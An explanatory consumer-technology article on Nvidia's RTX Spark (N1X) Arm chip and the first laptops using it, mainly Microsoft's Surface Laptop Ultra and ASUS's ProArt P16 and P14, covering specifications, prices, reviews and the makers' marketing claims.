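# The First Nvidia RTX Spark Laptops from ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI

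## The RTX Spark chip and the October 2026 launch

RTX Spark is Nvidia's chip platform for Windows PCs. It combines an Arm processor and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), which share a single pool of memory. ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI began selling the first RTX Spark laptops on October 16, 2026, according to CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」搭載ノートPCがASUS・Dell・HP・Lenovo・Microsoft・MSIから発売* (2026), a Japanese news report. Gibson (2026), in *OEMs roll out Nvidia RTC Spark laptops*, reprinted much of the launch announcement, in which Nvidia advertised up to 128 GB of shared memory, "all-day" battery life and enough computing power to run AI models on the laptop instead of in a data center. Nvidia particularly emphasized agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software.

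The chip was news partly because its processor came from neither AMD nor Intel. Timm's German review, *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, points out that anyone who wanted an Nvidia GPU under Windows previously had to pair it with a processor from one of those two companies. The chip's memory was also news. A GPU runs an AI model best when all the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, fit in memory the GPU can reach quickly. Android Authority's *NVIDIA RTX Spark explained* puts GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model with about 120 billion parameters, at around 80 GB. That is far more than the graphics memory of an ordinary gaming laptop.

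HP's ZBook Ultra G1a, a Windows laptop with an AMD processor, already had 128 GB of memory. RTX Spark made a pool that large available to an Nvidia GPU, and therefore to CUDA, the Nvidia programming software that much AI work depends on.

### How the chip works

The general-purpose processor, which Nvidia calls the Grace CPU, has up to 20 cores that use the Arm instruction set, as nearly all phones do. In its June press release, Nvidia (2026) said MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of Arm chips, collaborated on the CPU and contributed to its power efficiency and connectivity.

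Next to it is a GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation with up to 6,144 CUDA cores, small arithmetic units that work in parallel. It also has Tensor Cores, which specialize in the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's computation. PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX Spark Superchip could change the gaming PC landscape forever* notes that Nvidia's RTX 5070 graphics card has the same number of CUDA cores. The laptop GPU is likely to be slower, though, because the whole chip, including the CPU, has a power range of only 45 to 80 watts, and its memory is slower than a graphics card's.

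The CPU and GPU are separate pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia described this design to journalists in Tokyo on November 2, according to Leveluplogy's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」は何がすごい？* (2026). Timm traces the design to the GB10, which Nvidia first sold in 2025 inside the DGX Spark, a small Linux computer for AI developers. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) found one die with the CPU and memory subsystem and a second with the GPU. Nvidia's NVLink-C2C connects the two dies and carries up to about 600 GB a second, five times as much as PCI Express Gen 5, which usually connects a processor to a graphics card. TechSpot gives the same 600 GB/s for RTX Spark.

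That link makes unified memory practical. In a conventional gaming laptop, the CPU uses system memory and the GPU has its own smaller, faster memory. If a model is too large for the graphics memory, part of it has to stay in system memory, and the machine must either move data across PCI Express or leave some of the work to the CPU, both of which are slow. With unified memory, the two processors share one pool, so neither needs its own copy of the data.

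Some laptops with x86 processors from Intel or AMD also let the CPU and GPU share the same memory chips, but they partition the memory between the two. HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* gives the ZBook as an example. The reviewer had to divide its memory by hand in the firmware settings, and a job that outgrew the GPU's share had to swap data in and out. The reviewer found no fixed split on the DGX Spark, where either processor could use all 128 GB.

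Windows limits how much memory the GPU can use. Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) announced a higher limit, along with larger memory pages for heavy workloads. However, a footnote to Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* product page puts the GPU's maximum below the 128 GB total and says it depends on configuration and workload. A 128 GB laptop therefore does not have room to run a 128 GB model on its GPU, even before counting the memory that Windows and other programs use.

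The main cost of this design is bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Published figures differ: Android Authority has 273 GB/s and PCGamesN 300 GB/s. The memory's speed grade probably explains the gap. Tom's Guide's *All 8 laptops launching with Nvidia RTX Spark this fall* gives LPDDR5X 9400 for the two ASUS machines, which means 9,400 million transfers a second. The connection is 256 bits wide, or 32 bytes, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026), so:

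9,400 million transfers × 32 bytes ≈ 301 GB/s

The lower number comes from Nvidia's *DGX Spark* specifications and may have carried over from that older machine. Either figure is well under half of the about 768 GB/s that Android Authority cites for graphics cards with dedicated memory. RTX Spark can hold much larger models than such a card but reads them more slowly. That speed matters because a language model has to reread the parameters it is using for every token (a word or part of one) that it writes. Kampman's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* described the same tradeoff in the DGX Spark, which has ample computing power and capacity but compromises on bandwidth.

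### The two versions of the N1X

Nvidia calls the chip in these laptops the N1X, a name that covers two different products. The memory sizes on offer have changed since Nvidia first stated them.

| | Higher N1X | Lower N1X |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 20 | 18 |
| CUDA cores | 6,144 | 5,120 |
| Memory, as of September 3, 2026 | 24–128 GB | 24–32 GB |
| Memory, as of November 17, 2026 | up to 128 GB | up to 64 GB |
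| Power range in laptops | 45–80 W | 45–80 W |
| Type of machine | laptops and compact desktops | laptops only |

The September ranges come from Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026), and the later ones from Nvidia's specification page. The 64 GB ceiling for the lower version was somewhat expected, because in August Notebookcheck had reported on two engineering samples in the Geekbench benchmark's results database, one with 18 cores and one with 20, and both had 64 GB.

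Those samples also allow an early comparison of the two CPUs. The 20-core chip scored 23,126 with all cores working and the 18-core chip scored 21,776, a difference of about 6 percent. On a single core they were nearly level, at 2,570 and 2,541. The two versions differ more in the graphics processor, which matters most for local AI and games. The higher version has a fifth more CUDA cores.

Buyers can't always tell which chip a laptop has from its memory size. A machine with 128 GB must have the higher-end version, but one with 24, 32 or (by November) 64 GB could have either, so buyers have to check the core count. Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra is available with either chip. The base model has 24 GB and the lower-end CPU and GPU, while the 128 GB model tested in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review* (Barr, 2026) has the 20-core chip.

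### What "up to 1 petaflop of FP4" means

A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. FP4 is a number format with four bits, enough for sixteen bit patterns, while ordinary scientific computing uses 32 or 64 bits. Four bits are too imprecise for most calculations, but many AI models still work reasonably well with them. Storing parameters in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory but somewhat reduces quality, and Blackwell's Tensor Cores can process more of these shorter numbers at once. The petaflop figure therefore doesn't measure how fast the chip runs games or AI models that use more precise formats.

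In a footnote, Microsoft's *Building the next generation of devices for developers* (2026) attributes its AI figure to Nvidia and describes it as theoretical. The figure also depends on "the sparsity feature", which lets the Tensor Cores skip multiplications by zero when two parameters in every group of four are zero. The advertised rate includes the skipped operations, so a model without that pattern can reach at most half of it, about 500 trillion operations a second, and real programs fall short of theoretical peaks.

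Nvidia attached the same condition to the DGX Spark, which is also rated at 1 petaflop. Kampman called that figure "mostly marketing", since the theoretical rate only falls as precision rises. This seems fair for RTX Spark too, because the chips are closely related. The petaflop rating is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a particular model will respond, though that doesn't mean the chip is slow.

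The lower version of the chip, used in the cheapest configurations, probably falls short of the theoretical 1 petaflop. Nvidia has published no separate figure for it; "up to 1 petaflop" describes the platform as a whole. The lower version has 5,120 CUDA cores against 6,144 in the higher version, and proportionally fewer Tensor Cores, so it would reach about 0.83 petaflops at the same clock speed. Its GPU would have to run 20 percent faster to make up the difference, which seems unlikely within the same power range.

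### From Computex to the shops

Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark on June 1, 2026, in Taipei, during the Computex trade show. It promised laptops and small desktops "this fall" from the six makers, with Acer and Gigabyte to follow. Microsoft's accompanying post named eight laptops, including Microsoft's own. An early press list, Manila Bulletin's *Every confirmed NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops announced at Computex 2026* (2026), had only six, one per maker, and left out the ASUS ProArt P14 and the HP OmniBook Ultra 16.

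On September 3 at IFA, the consumer electronics fair in Berlin, Nvidia made the N1X name official, disclosed the lower version and set the launch for October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops*. Lenovo added a ninth laptop, the Yoga 9n 2-in-1, and Acer added a mini desktop. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Packing 1 Petaflop Of Local AI*, quoted an Nvidia statement that these new designs would join those from six makers already due to ship in October. Windows Central expected the lower version to bring prices closer to $2,000.

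Prices turned out higher, starting at $2,599 when preorders opened on October 7, and the first machines were to ship on Friday, October 16 (Roach, 2026, *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*). Hunt (2026) rounded up the models for Windows Central that day in *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?*, whose top picture shows five laptops, none from Lenovo. Reviews of the platform appeared on October 15, a day before sales began.

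| Laptop | First named | In the picture for Hunt's preorder roundup, October 7 | At Nvidia's Tokyo event, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | June | yes | already on sale |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | June | yes | – |
| ASUS ProArt P14 | June | no | on show |
| Dell XPS 16 Creator Edition | June | yes | on show |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | June | yes | on show |
| HP OmniBook X 14 | June | no | – |
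| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | June | no | on sale in Japan from that day |
| Lenovo Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | September | no | – |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | June | yes | on show |

Nvidia announced in October that all six makers were "rolling out" laptops, wording that allows for a staggered start. Lenovo's Yoga Pro 9n is the clearest case. Microsoft named it among the first machines, but Leveluplogy reports that Japanese sales began only on November 2, more than two weeks after the official launch.

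At Computex in June, Nvidia advertised 12K video editing. At the October launch, it promised 8K editing and rendering of 3D scenes up to 90 GB "even when unplugged". The later claim is for a lower resolution but is more useful for a laptop.

### Windows on Arm and Prism

Most Windows programs consist of x86 instructions, which Intel and AMD processors can execute directly but Arm processors cannot. RTX Spark laptops have Arm processors, so they use the Arm edition of Windows 11, which runs a program natively if its developer has produced an Arm version. Otherwise, a Microsoft emulator named Prism translates the x86 instructions into Arm instructions while the program is running and keeps translated code for reuse.

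Prism runs both 32-bit and 64-bit x86 programs. Microsoft had earlier added support for AVX and AVX2, x86 instructions that process several numbers at once and that some creative programs and games need in order to start. For RTX Spark, Microsoft also tuned the emulator to the new CPU. Many of the programs that Nvidia's intended buyers use no longer need Prism. Microsoft's list of native programs includes Blender for 3D work, DaVinci Resolve for video, and Adobe's Photoshop and Premiere. MATLAB, which engineers use for numerical computing, officially supports these machines through Prism. Adobe's support for RTX Spark was still unfinished at launch. Nvidia's announcement describes it as a beta release for Photoshop and Premiere, with the Substance 3D programs to come later.

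In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that "every single application that Windows has ever run" would work on the chip, according to PCGamesN. Launch reviewers had a less smooth experience. Barr, who used the Surface Laptop Ultra for more than a week, found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on any x86 machine. They were slow on later starts as well as the first, though stored translations ought to help most from the second start onward. Barr also ran into software bugs, but still rated the machine highly and considered it Microsoft's best laptop yet.

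In *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, Chiappetta (2026) praised the platform's graphics, AI and multi-core performance but listed low single-thread scores as a weakness. The two complaints may be connected. Emulation gives the CPU extra work, and a program that does much of its loading on one core cannot spread that work over the other 19.

Local AI largely avoids this problem because CUDA runs natively on RTX Spark. Games are more difficult to support, and speed is only part of the reason. Many online games won't start without anti-cheat software, which often installs a driver in the Windows kernel. Prism cannot emulate drivers, so the anti-cheat developer has to supply an Arm version. Two widely used systems, Epic's Easy Anti-Cheat and BattlEye, had Arm versions before the launch, and Riot Games had confirmed that *League of Legends* and *Valorant* were coming to the platform. Chiappetta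 still listed some anti-cheat incompatibility among the drawbacks the day before the laptops went on sale.

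## Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra

The Surface Laptop Ultra is Microsoft's 15-inch RTX Spark laptop, which the company describes as its most powerful Surface yet. Orders opened on October 7, 2026, and Microsoft expected to ship the first machines on October 16 (Bowden, *Microsoft finally confirms Surface Laptop Ultra pricing and release date*, 2026). It started at about $2,600, less than five rival machines priced from around $3,000 to $3,800 (TechSpot, *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip*, 2026). The $2,600 model is much weaker than the nearly $6,000 one that several reviewers received, and the two suit different buyers.

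### Configurations and US prices

All versions have the same case, screen and ports, so a buyer chooses only the chip, memory and storage. Windows Central's *I looked at every Surface Laptop Ultra configuration* listed US prices for three versions on October 7. Microsoft also sells versions with two memory sizes in between.

| Chip | Memory | Storage | Windows 11 edition | US price, October 7, 2026 |
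|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower N1X (18 CPU cores, 5,120 CUDA cores) | 24 GB | 512 GB | Home | $2,599.99 |
| Higher N1X (20 CPU cores, 6,144 CUDA cores) | 32 GB | 1 TB | Pro | $3,699.99 |
| Higher N1X | 48 GB | 1 TB | Pro | between $3,699.99 and $5,899.99 (inferred) |
| Higher N1X | 64 GB | 1 TB | Pro | between $3,699.99 and $5,899.99 (inferred) |
| Higher N1X | 128 GB | 1 TB | Pro | $5,899.99 |

Going from 32 GB to 128 GB of memory with the same chip and drive costs $2,200, or about $23 per gigabyte. At that rate, the 48 GB model would cost roughly $4,070 and the 64 GB model roughly $4,430, but Microsoft may not charge the same rate for every upgrade.

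The first step up costs $1,100 more and adds only 8 GB of memory, but it also brings the higher chip, twice the storage and the Pro edition of Windows, which adds management and security features for businesses. The drive is also faster. TechSpot reports that the 512 GB drive uses PCIe 4.0, while the larger ones use PCIe 5.0, which has twice the bandwidth. Windows Central recommended that most advanced users start with the $3,699.99 model.

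Hanson (2026), in TechRadar's *I wanted to love the Surface Laptop Ultra*, criticizes the base model's small drive. Windows alone takes up around 100 GB, and the creative professionals Microsoft hopes to attract tend to have very large files. Owners can replace the drive later, but probably not the memory, because manufacturers normally solder this type (LPDDR5X) in place and Microsoft advertises only the storage as upgradeable. Anyone who might want to run large AI models should therefore decide how much memory they need before buying.

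It isn't quite certain that $5,899.99 is the maximum price. Windows Central describes the configuration at that price as the top of the line, but Microsoft also offers 2 TB drives. Either the 2 TB drive isn't available with 128 GB of memory, or the most expensive version costs more than $5,899.99.

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra review* (Freedman, 2026), published on October 16, included an Amazon listing for a 1 TB model at $3,199.99, $500 less than the cheapest 1 TB model in the launch list. The listing didn't specify the chip or memory, so the price could have reflected a discount or a version with the lower-end chip and a larger drive. By about November 21, when Hanson's review appeared, Amazon listed the 512 GB model at $2,537, a saving of $63.

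### Screen, case and ports

The mini-LED touchscreen is lit from behind by many small LEDs that can dim in separate zones. It refreshes up to 120 times a second and covers all of DCI-P3, a range of colors used in film production. Microsoft advertises a peak brightness of 2,000 nits for high-dynamic-range (HDR) video with a bright patch filling 10 percent of the screen. It acknowledges in a footnote that sustained brightness and brightness in ordinary use are lower. Freedman called the screen exceptionally bright, and Barr counted it among the laptop's strengths.

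TechSpot calls the screen 4K, apparently loosely. The June specifications in Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra announced with up to 128GB of memory* list a 3:2 aspect ratio and 262 pixels per inch. On a 15-inch screen, that is roughly 3,270 by 2,180 pixels, or about 14 percent fewer pixels in total than a 3,840 by 2,160 4K screen. The picture should still be very sharp.

The touchscreen doesn't support the Surface Pen, the Surface Slim Pen or similar accessories, according to Microsoft's footnotes. This is a more practical limitation for artists and a surprising omission in a laptop for creative work. It leaves people who draw on the screen with the less powerful Surface Pro.

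At 4.5 pounds and 18 mm thick, the laptop is heavy for its size. Barr found it thicker than both the 14-inch and 16-inch MacBook Pro, nearly a pound heavier than several versions of the 14-inch model, and only slightly lighter than the 16-inch one. It was also a little heavier than Lenovo's Legion 5i gaming laptop, though thinner. Freedman attributed the weight to the cooling that a chip for AI models needs, and also heard a lot of fan noise. But the aluminum case is very stiff. Barr could not make the keyboard flex, and Hellard (2026), in *The Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra has all the on-device AI*, praised the solid build but found the keys a little small.

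Microsoft gave the laptop more ports than any other Surface Laptop:

- three USB-C ports with USB4, one of them magnetic
- one USB-A port
- HDMI 2.1b
- an SD card reader
- a 3.5 mm headphone jack

Two of the USB-C ports and the HDMI port can together drive three 4K monitors at 60 Hz, according to TechSpot. The third USB-C port holds the charging cable with magnets, so a tug should pull the cable free instead of dragging the laptop off a table. Apple's MagSafe works similarly but needs Apple's own connector. Microsoft counts the magnetic port among the laptop's three USB4 ports, which suggests it carries data as well as power.

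The port charges the laptop at up to 140 watts, and Microsoft includes a 140-watt adapter in the United States. Fast charging also works with other USB-C chargers that supply at least 115 watts. Bowden's headline called the port the world's first of its kind, and Freedman found it fun and useful.

Microsoft also made the laptop fairly easy to repair. The screws for the bottom plate are under the feet, and labels inside help guide repairs. Microsoft publishes repair guides and sells parts through its own store and iFixit, a repair company.

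### Microsoft's case for the laptop

When Microsoft announced the laptop in June, it emphasized AI development first and other creative and programming work second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra wields Nvidia's RTX Spark superchip* (2026). By October 8 Microsoft had shifted its emphasis, describing a laptop for "world makers and creative pros" and listing video editing, 3D modeling, engineering and games as suitable uses alongside software development and local AI. Microsoft recommends the ordinary Surface Laptop for people who mostly browse the web, stream video and use office programs.

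Microsoft proposes that owners of the Surface Laptop Ultra run agents, routine tasks and sensitive work on the laptop and "reserve the cloud for larger AI workloads". It doesn't expect the laptop to replace AI services in data centers. Developers could test a model or an agent without relying on a cloud service for each attempt, and companies could keep proprietary code and customer data on their own machines.

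The privacy argument is reasonable but depends on how the owner divides work between the laptop and the cloud. If an agent on the laptop passes a difficult step to a cloud model, the data for that step leaves the laptop too. A company that can't allow this needs a local model good enough for the whole job, which usually means a larger model and more memory.

Microsoft's product page advertises agents that use models with up to 120 billion parameters, which is rather misleading for buyers of the cheaper models. The footnote refers to the chip's theoretical computing rate and does not mention memory. GPT-OSS 120B needs around 80 GB, so only the 128 GB option, out of five memory sizes, is enough. The 128 GB laptop costs $5,899.99, while the price at the top of the page is $2,599.99.

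Windows makes little use of the new hardware so far. Microsoft says the laptop will be a Copilot+ PC, its label for computers with a neural processing unit (NPU), a small processor for the AI features built into Windows. In October, Microsoft was still promising more details about which features would be available. Freedman objected mainly that ordinary Windows users get nothing new from RTX Spark. For now, owners who want to use the GPU for AI have to find and set up much of the software themselves.

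Microsoft plainly means the laptop to compete with Apple's. One promotional page is titled "Break up with your MacBook and get up to $1,000", and Microsoft made a similar offer in Canada of up to 1,300 Canadian dollars. The product page also compares the laptop's speed with a MacBook Pro's. For developers who don't need a portable computer, Microsoft has the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a small desktop with the higher-end chip. TechSpot gives its starting price as $6,000, about the same as the 128 GB laptop's.

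### Speed in general and graphics work

Microsoft's best-known comparisons are against a 16-inch MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip. Microsoft paid Principled Technologies, a testing company, to run them in September and October 2026 using preproduction Windows laptops. All the machines had 64 GB of memory.

In the first test, the Windows laptops displayed up to 5.1 times as many frames per second in City Sample, a demonstration scene for the Unreal Engine 5 graphics software. This is much less impressive than it sounds. The Windows machines used Nvidia's DLSS Frame Generation at a setting of four, so the GPU rendered one frame in four and an AI model generated the other three. The MacBook rendered every frame. Dividing the advertised advantage by four gives a better idea of the difference in rendering:

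5.1 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.3

Even the 1.3 figure may not be a like-for-like comparison. The Windows laptops also used DLSS Super Resolution, which renders each frame at a lower resolution and uses AI to enlarge it, here to 2,560 by 1,440 pixels. Microsoft's footnote doesn't mention doing this on the MacBook. But generating the extra frames takes GPU time, so the Windows laptops might have rendered more frames with frame generation off. The test shows that the preview looks smoother on the Windows machines, which has some value for a 3D artist, but not that their GPU is five times as fast, or even that it is faster at the same work.

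The second test is more convincing because both kinds of machine had the same task. Principled Technologies had them generate short videos from text with LTX-2.3, a model with 22 billion parameters, and the Windows laptops were up to 5.4 times as fast. Each clip had 121 frames at a resolution of 1,280 by 720, which is about five seconds of video at 24 frames a second. This kind of task suits Nvidia's Tensor Cores and software. However, Microsoft chose and paid for the test, and the 5.4 figure is the best result.

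The choice of Apple chip also matters, because the M5 Pro is not Apple's fastest laptop chip of that generation. Barr compared the Surface with a MacBook Pro that had the more powerful M5 Max and judged the MacBook faster in both CPU and GPU performance. This is consistent with Microsoft's results, but it means the Surface is not generally faster than a MacBook Pro. Nvidia claims that the higher-end chip's GPU performs like the laptop version of its RTX 5070.

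There is less evidence about the CPU. Before the launch, someone posted an alleged prototype's results in Cinebench, which measures how quickly a processor renders a 3D scene. tbreak's *Leaked Surface Laptop Ultra prototype posts middling benchmarks* gives its Cinebench 2024 scores as 123 on a single core and 1,386 on all cores. Notebookcheck has single-core Cinebench 2024 scores for other computers.

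| Computer or processor | Cinebench 2024, single core |
|---|---|
| MacBook Pro 14 (M5) | 200 |
| MacBook Pro 16 (M4 Pro) | 178 |
| XMG Neo 16 laptop (Intel Core Ultra 9 275HX) | 138 |
| Alleged Surface Laptop Ultra prototype | 123 |

On these figures, the M5 is about 63 percent faster than the prototype on a single core, and the Intel laptop is about 12 percent faster. The comparison is rough because nobody has confirmed where the prototype came from and it used a preview version of Nvidia's driver. TechPowerUp, a hardware site, warned against comparing such informal results with those from controlled reviews.

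However, the finished laptop appears to have the same weakness. In a November 2 review, Hellard criticized its low single-core performance but praised its speed when a program uses many cores at once. That speed helps with rendering and compiling, but the laptop could still feel no quicker in everyday use than a cheaper one.

Many laptops with separate graphics cards slow down considerably on battery power, because the battery can't supply as much power as the charger. The Surface slowed down very little in Microsoft's tests. The company ran 20 benchmarks on a prerelease machine in August, and the scores on battery were between 95.6 and 101 percent of the plugged-in scores, averaging 99.6 percent. The tests used Windows's "Best Performance" power mode, which uses more energy. Barr's review also lists strong performance on battery among the laptop's advantages.

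### Why reviewers disagreed

Gizmodo gave the laptop an Editor's Choice badge on October 16. Its reviewer, Barr, thought the 128 GB version might be a personal favorite among the year's laptops, despite its weight and software problems. The same day, Bowden (2026), in *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, considered the $6,000 version very nearly the best alternative to a MacBook Pro.

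Freedman, who was more divided, called the Surface the most beautiful laptop Microsoft has made and said Windows on Arm has never worked better, but saw little reason for people who don't run AI models to pay so much. Hellard took an office worker's perspective and reached a similar view, since most of the chip's power would go to waste. Five weeks after the launch, Hanson went further and found the laptop hard to recommend to anyone except creative professionals who need strong graphics and also use a lot of local AI tools.

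These reviewers largely agree that the laptop is well built, good at AI work, heavy and very expensive. They disagree about battery life, which satisfied Barr but disappointed the three more critical reviewers. They disagree more about how much local AI is worth to a buyer. Barr saw the laptop as a good reason to start experimenting with language models and agents, but was not yet convinced by agents and would not advise spending nearly $6,000 just to run them. Hanson gave the laptop less credit for that potential and asked whether it was good value for work people already do.

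By the time Hanson wrote, Apple had also released new MacBook Pros with touchscreens. The 14-inch model cost about $300 more than the $2,599.99 base Surface, but it came with 1 TB of storage and an OLED screen that Hanson much preferred. This is a strong argument against the base Surface, which has half the storage and too little memory for the largest local models. It is a weaker argument against the 128 GB version, at least for people whose software needs CUDA, because a MacBook cannot run CUDA programs on its own GPU.

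## ASUS ProArt P16 and ProArt P14

ASUS offers RTX Spark in two sizes of ProArt, its line of laptops for photographers, video editors and 3D artists. The 16-inch ProArt P16 is a close rival to Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra. It has a screen an inch larger but weighs 0.6 pounds less. The 14-inch ProArt P14 is even lighter and started at the same price as the cheapest Surface, but ASUS had to limit the chip's power in the smaller case.

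### Size, screen and cooling

| | ProArt P16 | ProArt P14 |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 12.9 mm | 13.9 mm |
| Weight | 1.77 kg | 1.48 kg |
| Battery | up to 99 Wh | up to 90 Wh |
| Sharpest screen | 4K (3,840 × 2,400) | 3K (2,880 × 1,800) |
| Largest drive | 2 TB | 1 TB |
| Fans | 2 | 3 |

Stout's *ASUS ProArt P16, P14 RTX Spark* lists the P14 as 290 grams lighter than the P16 but a millimeter thicker. The comparison favors the P16 because it uses that laptop's thickness at its thinnest point, 12.9 mm. Ballerstatus' *ASUS ProArt RTX Spark* (2026), an article from the day preorders opened, gives 0.63 inches (16 mm) for the thickest part.

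The P14 has three fans, more than the larger P16, probably because its 14-inch case has less room for cooling parts and less surface to give off heat. ASUS claims the fans in both laptops stop completely under moderate load.

Both laptops have OLED touchscreens, in which each pixel produces its own light. ASUS advertises a 120 Hz refresh rate, up to 1,600 nits of peak HDR brightness and a color error (Delta E) below 1, which is usually too small to see. The P16's 4K screen has 283 pixels per inch, compared with about 243 on the P14. More important for people who draw, the 128 GB P16 supports a stylus, according to ASUS's specification sheet *ProArt P16 (H7607)*, while Microsoft's Surface doesn't.

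Both laptops have three USB4 ports, one USB-A port, HDMI 2.1, a headphone jack and an SD card reader, and both come with a 140-watt USB-C charger. The P16's card reader uses the fast SD Express 7.0 standard. ASUS has described the P14's reader as SD Express 4.0 in one place and SD 4.0 in another. Those are different standards, so anyone who regularly copies a lot of footage may want to check which one it has before buying.

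The 128 GB P16 has two slots for PCIe 5.0 drives, but ASUS supplies it with a slower PCIe 4.0 drive. This may explain a complaint in Windows Central's *ASUS’s ProArt P16 RTX Spark review* that the storage is slower than competitors'. Owners can add a faster drive in the second slot if all its chips are on one side. They can't add memory because ASUS solders it to the board.

### Memory sizes, prices and shops

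Ballerstatus lists the P16 with 24, 32, 64 or 128 GB of memory and the P14 with 24, 32, 48 or 128 GB, so P14 buyers who need more than 48 GB have to choose 128 GB. Stout lists six memory sizes for the US, including a 36 GB version that Ballerstatus doesn't list for either laptop. It could be a configuration for particular shops, or a mistake.

| Memory | Laptop | N1X version | US price | US shops |
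|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | P14 and P16 | probably lower | P14: $2,599.99 (October 7, inferred); P16: $2,799.99 (October 24) | ASUS, Best Buy |
| 32 GB | P14 and P16 | could be either | – | ASUS, Best Buy |
| 36 GB | unclear | probably higher | – | ASUS, Best Buy |
| 48 GB | P14 | probably higher | – | ASUS, Best Buy |
| 64 GB | P16 | probably higher | $4,399.99 with 1 TB and 3K screen (October 24) | ASUS, Best Buy |
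| 128 GB | P14 and P16 | higher | P16: $6,999.99 with 2 TB and 4K screen (October 24) | ASUS, Best Buy, Micro Center |

ASUS confirms that the 128 GB P16 has the higher version of the N1X. The versions listed for the other models are inferences. In September, Nvidia offered the lower version only with 24 or 32 GB, so launch models with more than 32 GB most likely have the higher one. Microsoft's 24 GB laptop has the lower version, and ASUS's 24 GB models probably do too. Ballerstatus says the P16 and P14 use the same N1X silicon, but the N1X name covers both versions.

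Sources also differ on the starting price. Stout gives $2,599 for the ASUS laptops as a group, which matches the lowest preorder price in GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99*. Windows Central has the P16 starting at $2,799.99, so the lower price is almost certainly the P14's. Best Buy's late-November price of $2,399.99 for a P14 is consistent with a $200 discount from that price, which Roach (2026) reported for the 24 and 32 GB models on November 25 in *Save $200 with surprising deals on new Nvidia RTX Spark-powered Asus ProArt*.

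The 128 GB P16 costs $2,600 more than the 64 GB one. The difference also covers another terabyte of storage and the 4K screen, which ASUS requires with 128 GB and Windows Central considered unnecessary. At the Surface's rate of about $23 per gigabyte, the extra 64 GB of memory would account for roughly $1,470 of the difference, and the drive and screen for the other $1,130. People who only want the memory, to run a large model, may therefore do better with the 128 GB Surface, which has half the storage but was $1,100 cheaper at launch.

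The 24 to 48 GB versions were for sale on the ASUS and Best Buy websites and in some Best Buy stores. ASUS and Best Buy were also the main sellers of the larger memory sizes, and the computer store chain Micro Center had the 128 GB version. Stout gives October 16 as the US date for the whole range, not for each memory size, so some of the six may not have been in stock that day.

### Does running AI locally save money?

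In June, ASUS (2026) announced the laptops as the first Windows PCs "purpose-built for personal agents", which does little to distinguish them because five other makers had announced laptops with the same chip. In its October 8 press release, ASUS (2026) made a more practical argument for running AI locally. Cloud AI services often charge per token or per generated image, while a ProArt owner can rerun an agent or regenerate an image any number of times without paying again. Prompts, source files and project data can also stay on the laptop, and work can continue offline.

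ASUS does put a figure on the saving. As Ballerstatus reports, it claims that people who run demanding agents every day could spend more on cloud tokens in five to ten months than the laptop costs. This is a calculation, not a measurement, and a footnote lists its assumptions:

- a 128 GB P16 costing $6,000, spread over 36 months
- Anthropic's list prices and a promotional OpenAI rate, both checked in September 2026
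- 15 tokens read for every token written
- a 70 percent cache hit rate, meaning that the provider has recently processed 70 percent of the input and charges less to read it again

The size of the cloud bill that ASUS has in mind follows from the first assumption:

$6,000 ÷ 10 months = $600 a month

$6,000 ÷ 5 months = $1,200 a month

Few people spend that much on AI. The 128 GB P16 also cost a sixth more than ASUS assumed, which lengthens the payback time to about six to twelve months. Someone with a cloud bill of $100 a month would need nearly six years to recover the price, and the laptop might well be obsolete by then.

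A bigger problem is that ASUS compares different models. The cloud prices are for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which nobody can download and run on a ProArt. The laptop runs open models of up to about 120 billion parameters, according to ASUS. In June, the market research firm IDC (2026) expected such models to "likely always trail the frontier", at least until a leading AI company sells a subscription that divides work between the laptop and the cloud. ASUS partly concedes the point, since it still recommends cloud services for the largest models.

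For simple, repetitive jobs, a weaker model may be good enough, and the owner would save money. On harder jobs, it might need more attempts, or the owner might still have to pay for the cloud model. A fairer comparison would use the cloud price of the same open model, which is usually much lower, so the payback period would be longer.

For people who need a new laptop anyway, however, the relevant cost is only the extra $4,200 for the 128 GB model over the cheapest P16. Someone with ASUS's assumed cloud bill would recover that in three and a half to seven months. The argument is therefore plausible for a small group of heavy users whose work suits open models. But ASUS's estimate covers only tokens, so its claim about charges for generated images remains unsupported.

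### Bundled software

ASUS preloads two of its own AI programs. MuseTree generates images and video on the laptop with Black Forest Labs' FLUX image models and Alibaba's Wan video and image models. StoryCube organizes photos and videos by recognizing the scenes in them. MuseTree is more relevant to the cost argument, since it replaces services that usually charge per image or sell a monthly allowance.

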